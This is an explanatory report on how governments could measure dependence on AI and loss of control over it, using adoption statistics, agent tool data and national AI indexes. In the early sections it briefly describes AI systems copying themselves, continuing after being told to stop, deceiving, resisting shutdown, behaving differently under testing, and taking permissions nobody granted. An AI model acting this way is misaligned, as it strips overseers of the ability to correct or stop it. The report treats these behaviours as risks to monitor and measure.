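# Indicators a State Would Need to Detect Growing Dependence on AI or Loss of Control over It

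## Dependence, loss of control and what an indicator can show

Indicators of dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) and of loss of control over it are measures a government could use to tell whether its country would still manage without AI systems and whether people still direct what those systems do. Official statistics on AI mostly record adoption, meaning how many people, firms or agencies use AI and how often. They do not show what would happen if AI stopped working. A country where 80 percent of firms use AI might cope easily with losing it, while a country where 20 percent do might not, if one of those firms balances the electricity grid.

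Legislators have started to write loss of control into law and regulation. The term appears in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that the people who must act on such texts still lack a shared and usable understanding of the term.

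### Use, reliance and dependence

A driver merely uses a navigation app if she switches it on for a commute she knows by heart. She relies on it if she follows its turns without checking the road signs. She depends on it if she cannot get home in reasonable time when her phone dies. A count of how often she opens the app might be the same in all three cases.

As in the last case, a function depends on an AI system if, were the system withdrawn, people could neither keep the function running acceptably nor restore it in an acceptable time. In symbols, the function depends on the AI if *q(t)* stays below *q*-min for longer than *T*, where *q(t)* is the level of service at time *t* after the withdrawal, *q*-min is the lowest level the public can accept, and *T* is the longest time the public can bear anything lower.

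Suppose an ambulance control room handles 100 calls an hour with AI triage, must handle at least 80, and can tolerate ten minutes below that. Without the AI, the staff manage 60, and training more people takes three weeks, so the control room is dependent. Now suppose a tax office translates 100 letters a day with AI and 20 without it. Its output falls much more steeply, but if the letters can wait a month and the office can hire translators in two weeks, it does not depend on the AI in this sense. An adoption survey would not distinguish between the two, because both would report using AI.

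Dependence is therefore a property of a function, not of a technology or a person. It can grow even if the AI doesn't change, for instance when the last dispatcher who remembers the old procedure retires. It also varies with what becomes unavailable: an office that could switch to a rival supplier within a day depends on AI in general but not on any particular company.

Dependence is not in itself a fault. Hospitals know they depend on electricity, so they keep backup generators. The concern for a government is dependence that nobody has noticed, especially in critical functions, which are services whose interruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or the working of the state.

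### Two meanings of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers two different fears. In one, an AI system escapes the people who run it, for example by copying itself elsewhere or continuing after it is told to stop, and nobody can regain control of it. In the other, people hand AI one decision after another because it decides faster or more cheaply, until human wishes have little effect on what happens, even though no system has escaped.

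Official definitions lean towards the sudden version. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU code of practice has a broader definition, which is humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is broader still. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises it as covering a system that behaves contrary to instruction or operates beyond its intended scope, among several other things. A statistician using the International AI Safety Report's definition would probably have no cases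 to record yet, while an agent that went beyond its task might already count under the bill's.

Apollo Research ran into the same disorder on a larger scale. Its researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and found the definitions inconsistent. Some included failures that already happen in current systems, while others applied only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. So the researchers set definitions aside, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). The scenarios fell into three bands:

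- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: permanent and maximally severe, which Apollo Research equates with human extinction.

These bands are useful for counting chatbot misbehaviour separately from human extinction, but they suit slow change less well. A permanent loss of human influence that killed nobody would be too lasting for the middle band and too mild for the top one.

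*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines that slow loss. It starts from the observation that large social systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, broadly deliver what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without intending to, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them, and it would lose much of that reason if it came to depend on taxes on AI profits instead.

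According to this argument, once AI does the work better or more cheaply, the systems need people less and both sorts of influence weaken. A strike loses its force when the employer has a substitute for the workers, and households with less income have less say in what the economy produces. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The damage also spreads between systems, because companies that profit from the change can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and this can happen without any AI plotting it.

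One reply is that people adapted to earlier machines and grew richer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. The link between labour and influence seems more doubtful, since pensioners vote and shareholders who have never worked for a company can still direct it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people well off, but they still expect the human role in economic decisions to shrink. Their case is hard to judge because they describe mechanisms without estimating how far any of them has progressed, and they say the degree of disempowerment has yet to be estimated. In the milder form of their scenario, output grows fast and the economy looks healthy by the traditional figures, so those figures would not reveal the shift.

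Loss of control, defined broadly, means that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what AI systems do, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. It is separate from dependence, since a ministry can depend wholly on a system that it commands, and a laboratory can lose control of an experimental agent that nobody needs. But dependence can weaken control, because withdrawing a system is the last resort for controlling it, and dependence makes withdrawal more disruptive. In a 2025 paper on national security that Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang likewise write that armies and companies can lose control by growing too dependent on automation to exercise it.

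### Why the two need different instruments

A sudden escape happens at a particular time and involves a particular system, and its traces lie in the logs of whoever built or runs that system. Hours may matter, so to catch it a state needs constant monitoring close to the system, a duty to report and somebody ready to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found these arrangements limited. Detection relied on tests before release, in which a model may behave differently than in use, and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. The study also found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

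Gradual loss of control does not happen on a single date. If it can be detected at all, it is by comparing measurements taken years apart, using data from schools, ministries, courts and firms. A state would need to measure the same things in the same way repeatedly, as engineers do when they survey a building that may be sinking. It would also need a baseline, which cannot be added later. If no one tests how well caseworkers write decisions unaided in 2026, no one will be able to find out in 2031 how much the skill has declined.

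Neither instrument can replace the other. A yearly survey would miss a system that escaped and did its damage over a weekend. An incident log could stay empty throughout a gradual loss of control, since nothing need malfunction. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow their method from the engineering of safety-critical systems, stress that an arrangement of AIs may be hazardous even when each one operates exactly as its makers trained it to.

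The two dangers can be connected, however. Barrett and colleagues describe accounts in which threats and weaknesses accumulate slowly until a trigger causes an abrupt loss of control. Apollo Research describes a similar "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions that a single malfunction could set off a serious loss of control. People may create that state themselves by installing capable systems in high-stakes settings with broad permissions. Tracking over time where AI is deployed and what it is permitted to do would then also give some warning of a sudden loss of control.

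### Indicators and how they can mislead

In the engineering model that Barrett and colleagues use, control is a loop in which a controller acts on a process and learns its state through sensors. A government's sensors are its indicators, and a government with poor indicators may keep issuing instructions for some time after they stop having much effect.

**Indicator and indication.** An indicator is a sign that analysts define in advance as worth watching for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, "AI agents obtain permissions that nobody gave them" is an indicator, and a log that shows an agent doing so is an indication. Intelligence services draw this distinction in indications and warning, a method that American analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors, writing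 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, apply the method to AI with seven behavioural indicators, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Defining the indicators in advance makes it harder for analysts to read a pattern into whatever evidence turns up.

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator records harm already done. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once a task looks likely to be automated, well before the automation is complete. If they are right, a fall in the number of trainee air traffic controllers would be a leading indicator, and flights cancelled during an AI outage ten years later would be a lagging one. Leading indicators are more useful but less certain, since trainee numbers, for example, also fall when pay is bad. Lagging indicators may show no harm for a long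 time, but Apollo Research points out that an absence of incidents cannot establish that a system is safe.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A hospital might count staff accounts for an AI assistant and report the total as its dependence on AI. The count can be accurate and still not measure dependence, because half the accounts may be idle while a single account runs the scheduling system without which no operation can start.

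A count of events means little without a **denominator**, the amount of use or exposure over which they occurred. If AI systems cause 200 incidents in 10 million uses one year and 400 in 40 million the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved, from 20 per million to 10. For most AI incidents, the count is more or less public, but companies hold the data on use.

The most widely used official definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which published it in 2024. It defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, the operation of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the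 environment. An AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such an incident. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications became the first case before a new White House task force in October 2026. That was a hazard if nobody was harmed. Dependence fits these categories badly. A control room that can no longer work without its AI has suffered none of the listed harms, so its dependence will not count as an incident until the system fails.

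### Which state bodies watch AI

The four bodies mentioned most often focus more on AI models and the companies that make them than on the hospitals, ministries and firms that use them.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding documents, evaluating a model, ordering a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and imposing fines.

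The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body in the British government's technology department. It studies the risks of advanced models and tests them, often before release. It relies on developers' agreement to test their models and has no statutory power to compel access or stop a release.

Its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows a presidential order of September 2026 requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The centre is part of the Commerce Department and assesses the safety of new models under voluntary arrangements with companies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes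 a weak institution that has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes research. Officials there have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could influence the findings. In June, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

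The newest of the four is the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan writes that the task force will also build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, but that its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

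On 3 December the task force met six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The underlying accord is voluntary, and ABC News reported that as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

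## Adoption statistics and what they cannot distinguish

Governments have plenty of figures on how many organisations use AI, but estimates for 2026 range from about a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten. Much of the spread comes from differences in whom researchers survey and what they count as "use", so an adoption figure means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

### How statisticians count adoption

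The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that each round goes to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in the sample, so any one business receives the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Businesses report whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. About one respondent in ten doesn't know, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). The newest results are in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table from the consultancy Kent Applied.

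In the European Union, national offices survey businesses with ten or more staff each year, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, publishes the combined results. A business counts as a user if it uses at least one AI technology, for instance to analyse text or generate images. The share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives a range from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. For 2026, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a rise of 11 percentage points in a year for Germany, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points for Finland.

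The EU also runs opinion polls called Eurobarometer. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) describes a poll of small and medium-sized firms that asked about AI together with "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign tasks or judge performance.

The OECD mostly compares surveys that other bodies carry out. Its review *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* compares countries' definitions of AI and their survey questions. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) used firm-level data from 15 member countries and found that larger firms use AI more, and that differences in industry do not fully explain this.

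Population surveys cover individuals instead of firms. The US Real-Time Population Survey has tracked every quarter since August 2024 whether people use generative AI, which produces text or images, at work and outside it. Official household data can take much longer to appear. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) reported in April 2026 the answers that about 30,000 households gave in June 2025.

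Some adoption counts don't rely on questionnaires. The index from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents this index alongside a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that they miss free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a business uses what it buys.

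The most detailed data are in AI companies' own usage logs. Anthropic publishes some of its data in the Economic Index, a series of reports in which a model sorts conversations with Claude by kind of work. The reports count conversations, not people or firms. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein 2026) compares several such datasets. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 36 percent of conversations on the Claude website in November 2025 and for 52 percent of use through the interface that lets businesses build Claude into their own software. Such work employs 1.8 percent of the world's workers. OpenAI's logs from an earlier period showed a similar share for ChatGPT, 37 percent. Logs can therefore show which kinds of work people bring to AI, but not what share of all work is done with it. Each company's logs also cover only its own customers.

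| Count | What counts as use | Unit | Frequency | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census business survey | Any business function, last two weeks | Businesses with employees | Every two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| German business survey | At least one AI technology | Businesses with 10 or more staff | Yearly | 37%, 2026 | Destatis |
| Finnish business survey | At least one AI technology | Businesses | Yearly | 55%, spring 2026 | Statistics Finland |
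| Eurobarometer | AI or algorithmic management | Small and medium-sized EU firms | Occasional | 42%, October 2026 | EUbusiness |
| Ramp AI Index | A payment for an AI product | US businesses in Ramp's data | Monthly | 55.9%, September 2026 | Benaich |
| McKinsey survey | Regular use in at least one function | Respondents describing their organisations | Yearly | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 | Benaich |
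| Real-Time Population Survey | Any generative AI at work | US workers | Quarterly | 41%, November 2025 | Allen |
| Claude website logs | Not applicable | Conversations | Every few months | 36% on computing and mathematics, November 2025 | Stein |

### How wording and unit change the figure

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that this phrase was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The reported share of businesses using AI jumped from about 10 percent to about 18 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026), although firms had not suddenly changed their habits.

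The jump also varied by industry, so no single conversion factor would join the two series. Allen calculates that the figure rose by 159 percent (7.5 percentage points) for manufacturing and by 47 percent (10.6 points) for professional services. A plausible reason is that law firms usually use AI in the service they sell, whereas a factory may use it only in its accounts department, a use the old question did not cover.

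People still draw conclusions from these series. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm unrelated to Apollo Research, published a chart of the Census data and concluded in its title that adoption by large companies was trending down. About 12 percent of the largest firms were answering yes at the time. Willison redrew the chart a year later and found about 40 percent, up from about 30 percent in February 2026, so the later growth was real, although the first part of the increase came with the new question.

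The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" and noting that this used to be called AI. The national share was 24.6 percent in the last round under the old name and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two, so the new name seems to have had little effect on the result. Among health care and social assistance businesses, the share fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, but figures for a single industry vary that much anyway.

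The choice of unit can matter even more. Suppose a town has ten employers. One has 910 staff and uses AI, and the other nine have ten staff each and don't. If 200 people at the large employer use the AI, adoption is 10 percent measured by firms, 20 percent measured by workers who use AI, and 91 percent measured by workers whose firm uses it.

Allen found the same pattern in US data from the end of 2025. The Census survey put adoption at 18 percent of firms, and the Real-Time Population Survey put it at 41 percent of workers. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap between the two business surveys to firm size, because large firms use AI more and employ most people.

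Weighting by employment probably explains only part of the gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own survey this way, the adoption figure rises from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Allen suggests several causes for the rest, including that respondents to the Census survey may think only substantial use counts and that senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

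Firms and workers that report using AI may also use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week.

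These findings suggest that most adopters could have managed without AI at the time, though they don't rule out dependence in a few critical places.

### Empowering and disempowering use

Better wording and finer units would make adoption metrics more accurate, but the metrics still wouldn't measure control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, makes this objection. It argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would welcome the change. A programmer who decides what to build and can tell whether the result is right may have gained control by having AI write the code. Another may accept code she doesn't understand because her employer no longer gives her time to read it. Both would count as adopters and might use AI for the same number of hours.

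The post suggests two questions that could help tell them apart: whether people can predict what the system will do, and whether they get the result they had in mind. Someone with a remote control for the whole universe would have little power if the buttons had no labels. An artist who carries out a particular vision is in a stronger position than one who picks the best of several images a model happened to produce. Researchers could also interview users, ask them directly whether they feel disempowered, or send reviewers cases they should reject and see whether they do. A commenter replied that planted cases mostly reveal failures that are easy to anticipate, and would miss an official who spots the error but stays silent for fear of liability.

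Adoption surveys have begun to include questions about control, but the answers do not yet show how much control people actually exercise. In the Eurobarometer poll, 90 percent of companies said that people take the decisions, and 61 percent said that AI helps them decide. The companies put the share of fully automated decisions at 2 percent. These answers offer some reassurance, but a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it could still honestly say that people take the decisions.

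The same difficulty affects *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that presents key indicators of gradual disempowerment alongside recent news. Its stated aim is to gather metrics of the influence of AI "over important societal functions". AI can gain influence over a function without people losing any, as when a translation system lets a court hear witnesses it could not otherwise have understood. Counts of how many people, firms or officials use AI, or how often they use it, would measure only adoption, as would the share of news articles written with AI. An indicator of disempowerment would have to record whether people keep their influence, for example whether editors can still stop a story.

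A government still needs adoption metrics as denominators, although a count of firms is a crude one. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to read scans, and harmful errors rise from 50 to 100 a year. The rate per hospital has doubled. But if each hospital went from 1,000 AI-read scans a year to 10,000, the rate per thousand scans fell from 0.5 to 0.1. A yes-or-no survey of AI use would give the number of hospitals but not the number of scans.

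Adoption metrics also help a state decide where to look for dependence. Finding out whether an organisation could work without AI is expensive, so there is little point in starting with organisations that don't use it. The Census survey also gives some advance notice of adoption. TechInformed, reporting on a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that just over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. A regulator could use such expectations to choose industries where it should measure people's skills before AI is adopted, while it can still get a baseline.

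However, a low adoption figure is weaker evidence of low dependence than it seems. A water company may truthfully report that it uses no AI even though its maintenance contractor uses AI to schedule every repair. Business surveys also leave out government ministries and agencies, so a government would have to survey those separately.

### Two agencies with the same adoption rate

Suppose two benefits agencies each have 200 caseworkers, and 180 in each use an AI system that reads applications and drafts decisions, so both report 90 percent adoption. Then the AI supplier goes offline. Agency A restores 95 percent of its normal output by hand within a day, while Agency B has restored only 40 percent after six weeks.

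Suppose each agency normally decides 1,000 claims per working day. A decides none on the first day and 950 a day from then on, while B's output climbs evenly from zero to 400 a day over six weeks. After those 30 working days, A has a backlog of 2,450 claims and B has one of about 24,000, which is still growing by 600 a day. If the public can tolerate output below 80 percent of normal for no more than a week, only B depends on the AI.

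Four more questions would have separated the agencies before the outage:

| Question | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| What share of decisions starts from an AI draft? | 50% | 95% |
| What would staff use instead, and when did they last use it? | The old case software, in a drill last spring | Nothing; the old licence ran out two years ago |
| How long would it take to restore 80 percent of normal output? | A day | Managers guess two weeks |
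| How many caseworkers decided a claim without AI in the past year? | 170 of 200 | 25 of 200 |

The question about time comes closest to the definition of dependence, but it is also the one managers are most likely to get wrong. B's managers had never tried going without the AI, so their answer of two weeks was a guess. A planned day without it would have given them a much better idea, though some decisions would have been late.

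The other answers help explain and check the time. A high share of AI-drafted output does not prove dependence, since A could draft 95 percent of its decisions with AI and still recover quickly if its staff kept in practice. A fallback may exist only on paper, so the date of its last use matters. The number of caseworkers who have recently worked without AI shows how many could take over immediately, but only a skills test would show how well they would do.

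Statistical offices could ask such questions without a new kind of survey. When the Census Bureau broadened its main question, it also began a supplement that covers 15 business functions, from finance to customer service, and asks about training and changes to workflow. The supplement also asks businesses that don't use AI why they don't. It could easily ask those that do how they would manage without it.

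### What agents have permission to do

Most adoption surveys also don't distinguish a chatbot that suggests a payment from an agent that makes it. An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, which are functions that let it read or change something outside itself, such as a calendar or a bank account. An agent's tools limit what it can do, so a record of them is a better indicator than an adoption rate of how much power people have handed over.

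Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 such tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

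Over those 16 months, action tools' share of total use rose from 27 to 65 percent. The main cause was the spread of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Tools for open-ended settings like these were 14 percent of the collection but 45 percent of downloads, so a simple count of published tools would have missed most of this growth.

Most of the action tools were for medium-stakes work, although tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein judged the stakes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Each tool takes the score of its occupation, so software that tidies a surgeon's notes could score as highly as software that changes a prescription. The study was also part of a trial in which the UK's financial authorities monitored agents' transaction tools. Regulators can follow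 this kind of indicator without waiting for companies to report.

The study measures use by downloads, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the 19,388 software packages that contained the tools. Downloads don't show how often a tool runs, since a company may install it once and run it a million times or a developer may never run it at all. Software work made up 90 percent of downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The rise in action tools is therefore good evidence of what developers want agents to do, but weaker evidence of what agents do in banks or ministries.

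Agents with the same tool can also differ in how freely they may use it. One company may require a person to approve each email its agent sends, while another lets its agent send thousands unchecked. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68 percent of those running agents allowed them at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such settings are private, and downloads do not reveal them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that regulators should judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it works, instead of by the computing power used to train its model. To do that, a state would have to ask the organisations that run agents which actions need a person's approval, and how often the agents act without it.

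## The OECD.AI Index and the Stanford AI Index

The OECD.AI Index and the Stanford AI Index cover research, investment, skills and law as well as AI adoption. The OECD's is a composite index, which combines many statistics into a few scores for each country. Stanford's, despite its name, is a yearly reference book that mostly lists its statistics separately. Both are meant to help people compare countries and follow policy. The figures provide little information about dependence on AI or loss of control over it, so a government that relies on them could miss signs of either.

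### How the OECD builds its index

The OECD (2026) published its index in February 2026 to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have carried out its Recommendation on AI. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann presented it at a summit in India as a way for policymakers to compare their AI policies with those of their peers, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

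The Recommendation contains ten principles, five of which are advice to governments. The index follows those five, with 28 indicators spread across them. They can be sorted by whether they concern a country's capacity (the resources it has for developing and using AI), its policy, its adoption of AI, or the risks:

| Policy area | Kind | What a high score would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | Capacity | Whether expertise survives the end of a contract |
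| Fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI | Capacity | Whether one agency learns from another's mistakes |
| Shaping the governance and policy environment | Policy | What officials did about a justified complaint |
| Building human capacity and preparing for changes in work | Capacity | Whether staff keep their skills once outside help ends |
| International co-operation | Policy | Whether the co-operation changed any decision |

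The last column draws on *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), which reviews what national indicators show about a country's ability to correct its technological choices. Three of the five areas are about capacity and two are about policy. None is devoted to adoption or risk, although individual indicators within an area may touch on either.

The OECD originally planned a broader index. An early project page, the OECD's *AI Index*, describes one that would draw on all ten principles and capture public trust and environmental impact. The published version does not draw on the five principles that concern AI systems themselves. One of these calls for people to be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, which is the closest the Recommendation comes to loss of control as defined here. The OECD could still add indicators for that principle. NRAT's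 *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, describes the index as modular, so new indicators can be added as they become available.

The same summary reports that the OECD calculated scores for 2023 and 2024, so the newest were more than a year old when published. The scores so far cover only the OECD's 38 members, which leaves out China. The OECD plans to extend the index to all members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that had 46 members in February 2026.

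### From raw figures to a score

In its technical paper, the OECD (2026) lists five steps between the raw data and the scores. Harmonisation makes data from different sources comparable, and imputation fills in missing values with estimates. Normalisation puts figures in different units, such as dollars and percentages, on a common scale. Weighting sets how much each figure counts, and aggregation combines the figures.

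An invented index with two indicators shows what these steps can do. One indicator is yearly investment in AI per person. The other is the share of high-risk AI systems that an independent body has tested for safety. A common way to normalise is to give the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and to place the others in proportion:

*score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)*

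Suppose investment ranges from $0 to $500 per person across all countries, and the share of tested systems from 0 to 80 percent.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Investment per person | $450 | $250 |
| Investment score | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| High-risk systems tested | 8% | 40% |
| Safety score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two countries tie, although 92 percent of A's high-risk systems are untested. If investment is weighted at 70 percent and safety at 30, A moves ahead with 0.66. Adding more indicators makes a low score on any one of them even harder to see. A country that scores 0.9 on four indicators and 0.1 on safety averages 0.74, which is higher than the average of a country that scores 0.7 on all five.

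Imputation can make this worse. If Country A doesn't report its safety testing and the statisticians fill the gap with an international average of 0.50, A's total rises from 0.50 to 0.70. A would then score higher by withholding its result than by reporting it truthfully.

One way to limit the problem is to multiply the two scores and take the square root instead of averaging them, which gives A 0.30 and B 0.50. Another is to apply a penalty. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares how countries govern AI, lowers a country's final score if a separate assessment finds AI systems there that pose unacceptable risks. The OECD publishes a separate score for each of the five policy areas, so readers can see when a country is strong in research and weak in policy, but strong and weak indicators can still cancel out within an area.

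People who build indexes know these difficulties well. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the paper behind a separate Stanford ranking of countries, cites a review that found substantial criticism of how composite indexes are weighted and aggregated.

For measuring dependence, normalisation may matter more than averaging. Suppose three countries test how well their officials work without AI, and the officials score 80, 60 and 40 out of 100. Normalised, these scores become 1, 0.5 and 0. Ten years later the officials score 40, 30 and 20, half their earlier scores. If the statisticians normalise again using the new highest and lowest values, the results are still 1, 0.5 and 0. An index like this could not reveal a decline shared by all countries, which AI systems that spread everywhere at once might well cause. Keeping the same end points every year would solve the problem, as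 would publishing the raw results.

### What a country has and what it keeps

Even an index with perfect arithmetic would mostly measure a country's resources. Tran argues that resources do not show whether institutions can still evaluate an AI system, correct a decision about it or leave it for an alternative. For a particular service, the review sets this out as a balance:

*dC/dt = χI − D*

Here *C* is the capability the service has retained, *I* is the rate at which opportunities to gain capability arrive, *χ* is the fraction of those opportunities the service turns into lasting capability, and *D* is the rate at which it loses capability, for example because experienced staff leave.

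An index that counted places on training courses would give the same score to a ministry that was gaining officials able to check AI systems and one that was losing them. Suppose two health ministries each offer 1,000 officials a year a course in checking AI systems. In the first, 80 percent learn to do it well and 300 trained officials leave or forget what they learned, so the ministry gains 500 capable officials. In the second, only 30 percent learn to do it well and 600 trained officials leave or forget, so the ministry ends the year with 300 fewer.

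Tran compared the evidence such a balance needs with national data from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. None of the three directly measured avoidable loss of capability, and none measured whether a country still had workable alternatives to the technology it had chosen. Evidence of alternatives would include a trial move to another supplier, records that the new supplier could read, and staff who still had the necessary skills. A test of dependence would need much the same evidence.

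Tran's equation is only a proposal, and the review doesn't estimate any of its terms. The review also doesn't show that countries lack these capabilities, because missing evidence could mean only that nobody has measured them. A country with a high OECD score might be well prepared for an AI outage because it has plenty of engineers and money. But it might also have used those engineers and that money to build services that no longer work without AI.

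### What the Stanford AI Index covers

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the ninth edition of its index on 13 April 2026. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) lists nine chapters. The chapters on technical performance and on research and development are mainly about capacity, one chapter covers policy and governance, and the chapter on responsible AI is about risk. The other five cover the economy, education, medicine, science and public opinion.

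The Stanford AI Index's best-known adoption figures are that 88 percent of companies use AI and that generative AI has reached 53 percent of the population, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The company figure is about three and a half times the US Census Bureau's latest figure for American businesses.

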